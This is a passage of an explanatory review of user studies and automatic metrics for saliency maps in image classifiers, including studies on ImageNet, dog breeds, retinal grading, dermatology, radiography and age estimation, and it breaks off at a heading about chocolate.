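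There seems to be no comparable experiment in which people use saliency maps to find shortcuts in vision transformers or vision-language models. Recent work has instead tried to automate more of the search. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches a vision transformer for concepts that influence its prediction of a class but rarely occur with that class in unbiased data, and reports examples for freight cars and hummingbirds. The AI agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance* proposes possible biases and tests them with experiments on the classifier. Such experiments can reveal that a classifier responds more strongly to white dogs, which a saliency map highlighting the dog would not show.

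*DEXTER* (2025) generates written reports about a classifier, and 100 crowd workers rated how well the reports reflected the presence or absence of gender bias. When a report already describes the bias, rating it doesn't test whether people can find the bias themselves.

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) still uses maps, and groups images by where the accidental and the intended evidence appear. An auditor could then inspect a few typical images from each group instead of hoping to come across one that reveals a flaw. This addresses a main difficulty in finding unknown flaws, but the auditor would still have to recognise that the highlighted evidence is wrong.

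## Judging an image with an AI's help

A radiologist mainly wants to know what the scan shows, while someone checking a model for shortcuts wants to know what the model used. The radiologist usually has the whole image and the AI's answer already, so a saliency map helps only if it adds something to them. In most experiments of this kind it adds little, and the studies are too small to show whether one attribution method adds more than another.

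### Accepting or rejecting a label

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) recruited 320 laypeople online. They showed each person photographs with the label a ResNet-34 had chosen, such as "lorikeet", and the network's confidence in it. Participants decided whether the label was right. One group of 161 saw photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 mostly everyday categories, and the other 159 people saw only dogs, from 120 breeds.

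Each person had one kind of help throughout. The first group saw only the label and the confidence score. Two other groups also saw a map, from Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation. A fourth saw a map from a program that marks the most conspicuous object in a photograph without using the classifier. The fifth saw the three training images from the predicted class that the network treated as most similar to the photograph.

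Before every question, participants in all groups read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three typical examples, so they didn't need to know already what a lorikeet, for example, looks like. After five practice questions with feedback, each person answered 40 more. Ten of these were easy questions to check that people were paying attention, and the results cover the other 30.

| | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
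|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, people shown similar images were significantly more accurate than people shown Grad-CAM or the unrelated map. The three kinds of map did not differ significantly from one another. On dog breeds, people shown Extremal Perturbation maps or similar images did significantly worse than people shown only the confidence score, but people shown Grad-CAM maps did not.

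Nguyen and colleagues attribute the ImageNet result to the maps, which often marked just the main object, whether the label was right or wrong. In one example, the network labelled a bee eater "lorikeet". A map that marks the bird cannot reveal this mistake, because a lorikeet is also a bird, but the similar images show lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee eater lacks. With dogs, the similar images often came from a breed that looked almost identical to the right one, and the maps tended to mark a large part of the body instead of a detail that distinguishes the breeds.

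The similar images may also have helped by giving people more examples. The group that saw them had six examples of the predicted class for every question, while the others had three. Comparing it with a group given three extra images chosen at random would have shown whether the similarity mattered.

The researchers repeated the ImageNet task with 11 machine learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who used similar images were right 76.7% of the time. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that knowing how Grad-CAM works made it more useful.

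### How much a null result can rule out

The ImageNet experiment compared only two attribution methods, so its results don't show that the choice of method is unimportant for this task. Nguyen and colleagues had also tried the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP in a pilot study, but dropped them because the maps were too noisy to be useful. The two remaining methods both produce smooth maps. The Extremal Perturbation maps were the sum of four smoothed masks that covered between 2.5% and 20% of the image. A comparison that included the noisy methods might well have shown larger differences.

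The groups were also small. On ImageNet, 32 people used Extremal Perturbation and 31 used Grad-CAM, with standard deviations of 6.88 and 8.11 points. The difference between the averages was 73.85 − 72.58 = 1.27 points, and its standard error was:

√(6.88²/32 + 8.11²/31) ≈ 1.9 points

The 95% interval for Extremal Perturbation's advantage over Grad-CAM therefore runs from roughly −2.4 to +5.0 points. The upper end is more than the 3.6 points by which similar images beat the confidence score alone, so the data do not rule out that the choice between these two methods matters as much as anything else in the experiment. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.3 points would require about 550 people per method.

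On dog breeds the order was reversed, with Grad-CAM 3.9 points ahead. Neither difference was significant. The estimated method-by-task interaction is 1.3 + 3.9 = 5.2 points, with a rough interval of −1 to 11, so the results are compatible with either a substantial interaction or none.

For dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation was significantly worse than the confidence score alone, and Grad-CAM was not. But the interval for the difference between the two methods is about −1 to 9 points, which includes zero, so the results don't show that Grad-CAM is the safer choice.

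### Why the share of wrong labels matters

The AI was wrong far more often in this experiment than it would be in normal use. For each collection, Nguyen and colleagues used 150 photographs that the network had labelled correctly, 150 that it had mislabelled, and 150 adversarial images, which are photographs with small changes calculated to mislead the network. Because two thirds of the labels were wrong, someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, which is higher than any of the five groups scored on dog breeds.

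Without the adversarial images, half of the labels were right. These are the results for the unaltered dog photographs:

| | Labels accepted | Accuracy when the label was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 66.7% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 69.1% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.3% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Unrelated map | 62.7% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
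| Three similar images | 73.4% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

People with Extremal Perturbation accepted more labels than people with the confidence score alone. This made them 3.9 points more accurate when the label was right and 9.2 points less accurate when it was wrong. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the AI is right. If p is the share of correct labels, the gain and the loss cancel out when:

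3.9 × p = 9.2 × (1 − p)

This gives p ≈ 0.70. At these rates, Extremal Perturbation would reduce accuracy when the AI is right half the time and improve it slightly when the AI is right 80% of the time.

The researchers also estimated the results for a realistic mix of images. They sorted the unaltered photographs by difficulty and by whether the label was right, then weighted each type by how often it occurs. For comparison, they calculated the accuracy of the AI alone, using a rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence.

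On ImageNet, the AI alone would be right 80.8% of the time, people with the confidence score 84.8%, and people with heatmaps up to 88.8%. People with the unrelated map also did better than the AI alone, by about 6 points or more, so much of the benefit may not depend on showing what the classifier used. Grad-CAM was the best attribution method in this comparison, although Extremal Perturbation had a higher average in the experiment itself.

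On dog breeds, people given the confidence score or any of the heatmaps did worse than the AI alone, which reached 81.1%. People shown similar images did best, at 82.9%, although similar images had been among the worst options in the experiment.

A few answers can change these estimates. Easy images make up about three quarters of the realistic ImageNet mix, and most of their labels are right. People recognised the right ones as correct 98.0% of the time with Grad-CAM and 92.2% with the confidence score alone, but each figure comes from only about 100 answers. Still, the reversals show that a ranking from a test with many wrong labels may not hold for an AI that is usually right.

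In *HIVE* (2021), Kim, Meister and colleagues found a similar problem in a study with nearly 1,000 participants. They tested Grad-CAM and three models designed to be interpretable. BagNet classifies small patches of an image separately, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of an image with typical examples. In one task, participants judged whether a single prediction was right. In another, they had to pick the correct prediction from several, each with its own explanation.

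The explanations led people to trust even incorrect predictions, and were too similar for people to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. The study tested only one attribution method, Grad-CAM, so it cannot show whether another would have worked better.

### Grading eye disease with Integrated Gradients

Doctors know much more about their images than laypeople know about dog breeds. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading for Diabetic Retinopathy*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) had ten ophthalmologists grade 1,796 photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the blood vessels of the eye. The doctors graded without help, with a model's grades, and with both the grades and an Integrated Gradients heatmap.

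The doctors' detection rate for disease that was at least moderately severe was 79% without help, 88% with the grades, and 89% with both the grades and the heatmap, according to a summary by Ophthalmology 360. The summary describes the two forms of help as equally effective in most cases.

The benefit also depended on expertise. Without help, general ophthalmologists chose the right grade 46.3% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the model and 62.3% for retina specialists, as Chief Healthcare Executive reported in *Google Finds that AI Can Improve Ophthalmologist's Accuracy*. With help, the general ophthalmologists matched the model and the specialists outperformed it. So the specialists could combine the model's grades with their own knowledge, while the general ophthalmologists gained about as much as they would have by copying those grades.

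However, the survey *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* points out that doctors were less accurate with the model's help when patients had no retinopathy. Misgrading a healthy eye means seeing disease that isn't there, so the help led to overdiagnosis. One plausible reason is that a heatmap always marks something. The marks can draw attention to a small lesion on a diseased retina, but they can also make a harmless spot on a healthy one look suspicious. Most eyes in a screening programme are healthy, so even a small increase in false alarms could affect many people.

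This is one of the few cases in which Integrated Gradients seems to have helped people. The same method did badly with the black border and didn't get past the pilot of the ImageNet study. A detailed map may suit retinal lesions because they are small and the doctors knew what they look like, but no other method was tested for comparison.

### What maps add to a doctor's AI

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, May 2026) reviews 51 studies with 861 clinicians in total. Thirty-seven of the studies used attribution methods, most commonly Grad-CAM. About two thirds of the studies had ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

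One of those eight separates the map's contribution from the AI's. It had 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 82.5% |
| AI's answer | 87.7% |
| AI's answer and SmoothGrad map | 88.5% |

The AI's answer improved accuracy significantly. Adding the map raised accuracy by another 0.8 points, or one extra correct answer for every five surgeons, which was not significant. The conditions always came in this order, so even that small gain could be due to practice. When the maps led surgeons to change their minds, 31% of the changes were wrong.

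Yet the review lists this study among the 23 of 34 that found a positive effect on clinical decisions, and cites the increase from 82.5% to 88.5%. Most of that increase came from the AI's answer, so anyone who reads the count as evidence for explanations will overestimate what the maps contributed.

Several other studies in the review also found no benefit. Sixteen orthopaedists were no more accurate when they saw coloured saliency maps in addition to the AI's predictions. In an emergency department, AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps did not change the diagnoses of COVID-19 that 45 physicians made from chest X-rays while treating real patients. A study at three medical centres did report a significant improvement with an AI that used Grad-CAM, but Ud Din and colleagues do not say how much of it was due to the maps.

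The choice of attribution method has received little attention in medicine. In one study, ten radiologists looked for prostate lesions using maps from methods including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The maps did not help them find more lesions. In a related study, radiologists found such maps hard to understand and complained that they marked the wrong places. With so few readers, these studies could easily miss a difference between methods. In another small study, the map's level of detail and colouring did seem to affect accuracy, but these depend on how the map is drawn as much as on the attribution method.

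### A better explanation of skin lesions

A 2025 study from dermatology looks like stronger evidence for maps. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Their average accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when it came with an explanation (p = 0.013). (This is balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and moles.)

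But the explanations gave dermatologists more information than ordinary saliency maps do. Chanda and colleagues had trained the AI on images in which dermatologists had marked the features they use for diagnosis. The AI named the feature it was most confident about and outlined where it appeared, whereas a Grad-CAM map shows only the location. The result supports explanations that use doctors' own terms, and it would be a mistake to count it as evidence for attribution methods.

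The gain was also small and uneven. Each dermatologist judged 16 images, so 2.8 points is less than half an image. With the explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The improvement was significant among the 51 who took part online but not among the 25 tested on site, though that group may have been too small to show an effect.

Everyone saw the same 16 images twice, first with the diagnosis alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the explanation. Nady and colleagues used the same fixed order for lung scans, but without a break. Chanda and colleagues cite research on radiologists to argue that doctors remember medical images poorly, which makes it less likely that the dermatologists recognised the lesions. They could still have become better at the task or more used to working with the AI, and no group saw the diagnosis alone both times.

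### A heatmap before the AI's answer

In all of these studies, people saw the map with or after the AI's answer. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed the map before the answer in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*. They asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. Participants first judged the X-rays alone, then with a Grad-CAM heatmap, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its confidence.

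The AI, a ResNet-152, had done well in the laboratory but was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. The researchers chose this low accuracy to find out how people deal with a poor system.

| | No help | Heatmap | AI's diagnosis added |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Abnormality present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |
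| No abnormality | 47.8% | 48.6% | 53.4% |

When the AI was right, the heatmap made no difference and the AI's diagnosis raised accuracy by 13 points. The heatmap significantly reduced accuracy when an abnormality was present (p = 0.015), from 63.3% to 50.7% among students and from 68.4% to 64.5% among qualified radiographers. Students were also more likely to say that the heatmap had changed their minds.

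A heatmap without a diagnosis is hard to interpret. A bright patch on the wrist could mean that the AI detected a fracture there, or that it examined the area and detected none. If the patch is in the wrong place, it can draw attention away from the real fracture. The eye study, in which doctors with the model's help did worse on healthy patients, was different because the doctors also had the model's grades and the model was much better.

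The conditions were far from those of a hospital. About 43% of participants used a mobile phone, and each person judged only three examinations in a survey of about 15 minutes. Only nine of the 21 examinations showed an abnormality, so the results for abnormal examinations depend heavily on a few X-rays. The last column is not quite comparable with the others, because participants judged each image separately when they had the heatmap but the whole examination when they had the diagnosis. The study provides stronger evidence that a Grad-CAM map is a poor substitute for a diagnosis than it does about how much harm such a map causes in practice.

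### What a meta-analysis can and cannot settle

Haag found much the same pattern after pooling 33 studies in which people made decisions with an AI's help, including many that did not involve images. The average gain from adding an explanation to the AI's answer was 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). In the ImageNet experiment, where the standard deviation was about 8 points, that gain would be less than one percentage point.

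Even this may be too optimistic, because the weaker studies reported larger benefits:

| Risk of bias | Effect of adding an explanation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

These groups differed significantly (p = 0.02). Without the studies at high risk of bias, the overall effect was 0.07 and no longer significant (p = 0.06).

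Haag also compared three types of explanation. Feature attribution had an effect of 0.11, explanations that show similar examples 0.07, and counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer, −0.02. Only attribution's effect was significantly different from zero, but the three types did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.49), so attribution has no proven advantage. The intervals for the other two are wide (−0.14 to 0.27 for examples and −0.26 to 0.21 for counterfactuals), so they could be somewhat better or worse than attribution.

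This comparison does not show which attribution method to use, because it groups them all as one type. That type includes Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and LIME, as well as methods that score words in a text or columns in a table. If one method helped people and another misled them, the average for the type could still be close to zero.

The results also apply only when people make the decision themselves. Haag excluded studies in which participants predicted the AI's answer, so the meta-analysis leaves out tasks like the husky-and-wolf one, where Grad-CAM helped most. Haag suspects that the effect of an explanation depends on how well its form fits the task, but the meta-analysis did not test this.

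## What map quality means and whether quality scores predict usefulness

User studies are slow and expensive, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that researchers have evaluated most attribution methods without one. Instead, researchers score each map and take a better score as a sign of a better method. Map "quality" can mean several things, so one has to know what these scores measure before asking whether they predict human performance.

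### Faithful, plausible or readable

Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model used. Plausibility is how well it matches the regions people consider relevant, and readability is how easily a viewer can tell what it marks. A map can do well on one of these and badly on another:

| High | Low | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Plausibility | A classifier recognises wolves by the snow, and the map marks the snow |
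| Plausibility | Faithfulness | For the same classifier, the map marks the wolf |
| Faithfulness | Readability | Thousands of scattered dots give the right score for every pixel |
| Readability | Faithfulness | A crisp outline of the wolf comes from an edge detector that never used the classifier |

The first row matters most to someone checking a model for shortcuts. Any faithful map of the flawed classifier looks wrong, so a developer who prefers plausible maps may discard the one that reveals the flaw.

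Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, measured how closely faithfulness and plausibility are related. They used maps of where people looked while naming or explaining the object in a photograph. When treated as explanations of two convolutional classifiers, ResNet-50 and Xception, these gaze maps were less faithful than Grad-CAM maps. The researchers then adjusted Grad-CAM to produce maps that resembled human gaze, which made the maps more plausible but, in most cases, slightly less faithful.

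For networks that locate vehicles in street scenes, by contrast, gaze maps were mostly more faithful than maps from existing methods, and imitating human gaze improved both plausibility and faithfulness in most tests. But even for these networks, a map's plausibility for a particular image barely predicted its faithfulness. The correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.18, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

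*There is More to Attention*, a 2025 paper on vision transformers, argues that plausibility should take precedence over other criteria because maps are for people. This is reasonable if the map is meant to direct a doctor's eye to a lesion, but if it is meant to expose a shortcut, the same rule would favour methods that mark the wolf even when the model relied on the snow.

### How the automatic scores work

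The deletion score is a common measure of faithfulness. A program removes the pixels with the highest attribution scores first, then the next highest, and records the classifier's output for the original class after each step. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve, so lower is better. Here are two invented maps of the same image:

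| Pixels deleted | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with map A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Output with map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

The area is about 0.24 for map A and 0.54 for map B, so map A is better. Insertion instead starts with an empty image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first, so a larger area is better.

The pointing game and intersection over union compare a map with a region that people have marked, so they measure plausibility. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies inside the marked region, and a method's result is its share of hits. Intersection over union first applies a threshold that turns the map into a region, then divides the overlap by the total area that either region covers:

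IoU = pixels in both regions ÷ pixels in at least one region

Suppose a map marks 20 pixels, and 10 of them fall on an object of 40 pixels. Together the map and the object cover 20 + 40 − 10 = 50 pixels, so the score is 10/50 = 0.2. If the map marked only the 10 pixels on the object, the score would be 10/40 = 0.25. This score is still low, even though the map might mark exactly the part of the object that the classifier uses.

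A different problem with the deletion score, as with occlusion, is that the output may fall just because the altered image is unlike the training data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) examined this in *AttributionLab* with a network whose weights they set by hand to count pixels of certain colours, so they knew exactly which pixels mattered. When they made the network respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks may do, tests based on removing pixels no longer measured faithfulness reliably.

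Scores also depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. Colin and colleagues note that the test favours attribution methods that use the same replacement internally. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, a study of networks that detect AI-generated photographs. With one network, filling deleted areas with the average colour instead of a blur turned the advantage of a whole family of methods into a disadvantage.

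### Rankings that change with the scoring rule

Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared seven methods on 500 images of skin lesions, using a ResNet-18 that distinguished melanomas from other lesions. The table shows the intersection over union between the maps from five of the methods and the lesion outlines at three thresholds. A threshold of 0.3 keeps every pixel that scores at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

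| | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

LIME ranks fourth at the lowest threshold, second at the middle one and first at the highest. Its rank improves because its score stays the same while the other methods mark less of the lesion as the threshold rises. Aksoy attributes LIME's constant score to its use of superpixels.

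Aksoy therefore recommends the area under the curve across 19 thresholds, which puts XRAI first and LIME second. This avoids choosing one threshold arbitrarily, but it gives equal weight to thresholds that nobody would use for display. The ranking also depends on the mix of lesion sizes in the collection, since Grad-CAM came sixth of seven on small lesions and third on large ones.

Kuturin and colleagues show that localisation scores can be misleading. They took 200 photographs in which an AI had edited one region and checked whether each map's highest point fell in that region. An edge detector, which uses no information from the network, succeeded 65.0% of the time. Occlusion, the best attribution method that produced a usable map for every photograph, succeeded 60.5% of the time. A blob placed in the middle of every image scored 56.0%, and a random map scored 7.5%.

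The edge detector's success does not mean that it explained the network. Removing the areas it highlighted did not lower the network's output detectably more than removing random areas, whereas removing the areas highlighted by occlusion clearly did. Edited objects often have strong edges or lie near the centre, which may be enough to win the pointing game. The edge detector also lost its lead on another localisation measure, the share of a map's positive score that falls inside the edited region, with 25.2% against occlusion's 28.7%.

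The faithfulness results depended on the network too. On the edited photographs, 12 of 17 maps did better than a random map with one network, but none did with an earlier version that classified almost every edited photograph as real. Kuturin and colleagues did not test whether any of the maps helped people.

### What a randomisation test can show

A saliency map that looks right may reflect the photograph more than the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. Both destroy what a network has learned and check whether the maps change.

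The first test replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and compared the new map with the original after each step. A method whose maps stay the same cannot be showing what the network learned. The second test used a new network, trained on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess on new images. If a method produces similar maps for this network and a properly trained one, it does not explain how images relate to their labels.

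The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially when the weights became random. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed. These maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector.

In Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps of a bird photograph, the bird's shape remained visible even after several blocks of layers had random weights, probably because both methods multiply by the input. But the signs of the scores changed almost immediately. The correlation between the old and new pixel rankings fell to about zero with signs included, but stayed much higher with signs ignored. A viewer who sees only the magnitude of the scores could therefore mistake a randomized network's map for a trained network's.

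Adebayo and colleagues present the tests as grounds for rejecting a method, and passing them shows only that the maps depend on the model in some way. For example, a method could add up all the network's weights and use the total to decide where to put a single dot. The dot would move whenever the weights changed, so the method would pass the first test, but the dot's position would not indicate which pixels mattered. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that their own test, which uses hand-set weights, can show that a method is unfaithful but cannot prove that it is faithful in general.

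Failing the weight test is not always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, there may be little else for any network's map to mark. The paper used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. On these, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation marked the right object and produced visibly different maps for a random network, so both passed. Guided Backpropagation may still be a poor choice for checking a model, but its failure on ordinary photographs is weaker evidence of this than it seems.

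### How people rank and rate maps

People can also judge plausibility directly. Schneider asked 33 people, most of them with basic knowledge of art history, to mark where a named thing, such as a snake or the Virgin Mary, appeared in a painting. They then ranked the maps of seven methods by how well each matched the area they had marked. CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and ScoreCAM ranked highest, while Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM ranked near the bottom. The order was broadly the same as in Schneider's automatic test of object location, which also measures plausibility.

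Agreement depended on what people were looking for. On a scale where 1 means everyone gave the same ranking, agreement was 0.83 for flowers in a Monet and 0.71 for a snake, but low for "lustful". Participants also made mistakes. In one painting, more of them marked the belt around a woman's hips than the red wedding girdle Schneider had in mind, and in another they often mistook other women for the Virgin Mary. A map that marked the right girdle could therefore get a poor ranking.

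Trust ratings are even further from being a test of the map. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) showed 65 graduate students maps from three versions of a network, all made with the same attribution method, plain gradients. The first version had ordinary training, the second was trained to resist adversarial images, and the third combined that resistance training with a step that smoothed its inner feature maps.

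| | Ordinary | Resistant | Resistant and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sufficient information" (1 to 5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| "I trust the classification" (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Most comprehensible map | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

The students preferred the smoothed network's cleaner maps, and many described the ordinary network's maps as too noisy. But their trust in the classifications rose by more than a point, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by about ten percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by a similar amount on the study's other image collection. The smoothed network resisted adversarial images much better, so trusting it more would make sense to someone worried about attacks. However, the students could hardly have known this from the maps, and they had no task that would have shown whether the cleaner maps helped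 them.

Automatic scores do not reliably predict such ratings either, at least for another type of explanation. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared seven automatic metrics with people's ratings of counterfactuals. More diverse explanations got lower ratings on several questions on one dataset, but higher ratings on another.

### Do better scores go with better performance?

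Three experiments compare automatic scores of saliency maps with what people achieved.

| | Methods | Automatic score | Relation to performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 2 | Overlap with the object, pointing game | Weak or none |
| Colin and colleagues | 6 | Deletion | Weak, possibly negative |
| Biessmann and Refiano | 3 | The network's own success with masked images | Different rankings |

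In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, people accepted or rejected a network's labels. The researchers took 150 correctly labelled photographs from each collection, scored the Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation maps, and correlated the scores with people's accuracy on the same photographs. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.22 for intersection over union, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for a stricter measure that counts a map as correct only if its box overlaps the object's by more than 0.5. All other correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

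A correlation of 0.22 means that the score accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because only about two people saw each photograph with a given type of map, so the measured accuracy for each photograph is very imprecise. For example, if true accuracy averaged 80% and varied between photographs with a standard deviation of 20 points, a true correlation of 0.35 would appear as about 0.22 with two answers per photograph. Even then, most of the variation in accuracy would be unrelated to the overlap.

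The choice of photographs may matter more. Nguyen and colleagues left out photographs the network misclassified, because the marked boxes belong to the true class, not to the class the network chose. We therefore can't tell from the correlations whether better-placed maps help people catch errors. The correlations also compare photographs within a single method. If large objects are both easy to recognise and easy for a map to mark, the scores and people's accuracy could rise together even if nobody looked at the map. A developer choosing between Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation needs to know whether the method with the higher average score helps more, which a correlation within one method cannot show.

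Colin and colleagues plotted the usefulness of six attribution methods in the husky, leaf and fox tasks against faithfulness, which they calculated as 1 minus the deletion score. The relationship was weak at most and may have been negative. Some of the methods with the best faithfulness scores were among the least useful in the husky and leaf tasks, where maps helped. Low faithfulness also did not explain why maps failed in the fox task.

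They also tested map complexity, estimated by how well a map compresses as a JPEG, as a rough measure of readability. In the husky task, simpler maps were more useful. The leaf task showed no clear pattern, and in the fox task the maps gave no benefit to predict. Simpler maps may have helped with huskies because they were easier to read, but smooth maps also suit a large patch of snow, so file size may only reflect how well a coarse map fits the cue.

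Usefulness was most strongly related to how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more alike they were, the less useful the maps. But all six methods had high similarity scores in the fox task, so the correlation may largely reflect the difference between that task and the others. The similarity score could help predict when maps will fail, but it is less useful for deciding which method to use.

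Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, gave a network the same partly masked faces that people had judged as angry or happy. No method was clearly best for the network, and at some mask sizes it did best with the plain gradient, which had been the worst method for people. The network's results may partly reflect how it reacts to the masking itself. Two rankings of only three methods would also agree by chance one time in six, so even a match could not have established a general rule.

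Guided Backpropagation helped people most with the faces, although it fails the randomisation test on ordinary photographs. Grad-CAM passes that test, but people judging ImageNet labels did about as well with maps unrelated to the classifier as with Grad-CAM's.

### From a better score to a more useful map

A more faithful map gives people better information about the model, but this helps only if they can read the map and their task requires that information. Someone naming a bird may benefit from a map that marks the beak even if the network ignored the beak, because the goal is to identify the bird.

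A map must still be faithful for people to judge the model by it. If a map does not depend on what the model used, anyone who draws the right conclusion from it is just lucky. The husky task supports this, because people who studied unrelated maps did far worse than people who studied Grad-CAM maps. The correlation with faithfulness leaves out the unrelated maps and covers only the six attribution methods. All six may be faithful enough for the task, so further gains in faithfulness might matter less than whether people can read the map.

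The weak correlation could also be due to flaws in the deletion score. If removing pixels is an unreliable test of faithfulness, as Zhang and colleagues argue, a method with a better score is not necessarily more faithful. Colin and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence against choosing a method by its deletion score, but much weaker evidence that faithfulness does not matter.

The quality scores also had little to predict, because the methods differed clearly only in the husky task. With only six methods in that task, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. Researchers would need about 29 methods to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

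They could reach that number more easily by applying a few methods at different layers and with different amounts of smoothing, although variants of the same method would not be fully independent. They could also keep the method fixed and make its maps worse on purpose, which tests the effect of quality without relying on differences between methods.

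## What happens when a map is wrong, distorted or too persuasive

Researchers can test whether the quality of a map matters by keeping the AI's answers the same and changing only the map. The results have been mixed. In one experiment, people did about as well with meaningless maps as with real ones, while in another, a highlight in the wrong place nearly doubled their errors. Much of the difference is probably due to whether people needed the highlighted location to do the task. A map can also change accuracy without giving people useful information, by making them more willing to agree with the AI.

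### Guessing ages with meaningless maps

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked crowd workers to guess people's ages from photographs of their faces. Each condition had about 83 participants, who made ten guesses each. In the conditions below, one group worked alone and the others saw predictions from the same network, a Wide ResNet, some with a map beside the prediction.

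The genuine maps showed Integrated Gradients scores for that network and mostly marked the eyes and the lines on the face. The misleading maps came from a second network, trained on photographs in which background brightness depended on the person's age. They often marked the background as well as the face. The random maps were blobs near the edge of the photograph.

| | Average error in years | 95% interval |
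|---|---|---|
| No help | 10.0 | 9.4 to 10.5 |
| AI's prediction | 8.4 | 7.8 to 9.0 |
| Prediction and genuine map | 8.0 | 7.5 to 8.5 |
| Prediction and misleading map | 8.5 | 8.0 to 9.1 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 | 8.1 to 9.2 |

Seeing the AI's prediction helped people guess ages, but adding a map of any kind made no significant difference. Bad maps did not make people significantly more wary of the AI. People's guesses stayed about as close to its predictions, even when those predictions were far off. People rated how reasonable the explanations seemed, giving the random maps 4.71 out of 7 and the genuine ones 5.37. One participant thought the AI had done a poor job of finding the face, but went along with its ages because they sounded mostly right.

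The experiment does not rule out a modest effect. The average error was 0.7 years larger with random maps than with genuine ones, with a rough 95% interval from 0 to 1.4 years. The upper end is close to the 1.6 years by which the prediction itself reduced people's error.

Still, there is good reason to expect maps to help little in this task. Müller suggests that people already know where to look on a face and that the hard part is turning wrinkles into a number. Consistent with this, genuine maps shown without the prediction had only a small, non-significant effect. Introducing the AI as a fallible teammate called Pat, with no map, led to the same average error as showing genuine maps.

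### Looking for faults in chocolate

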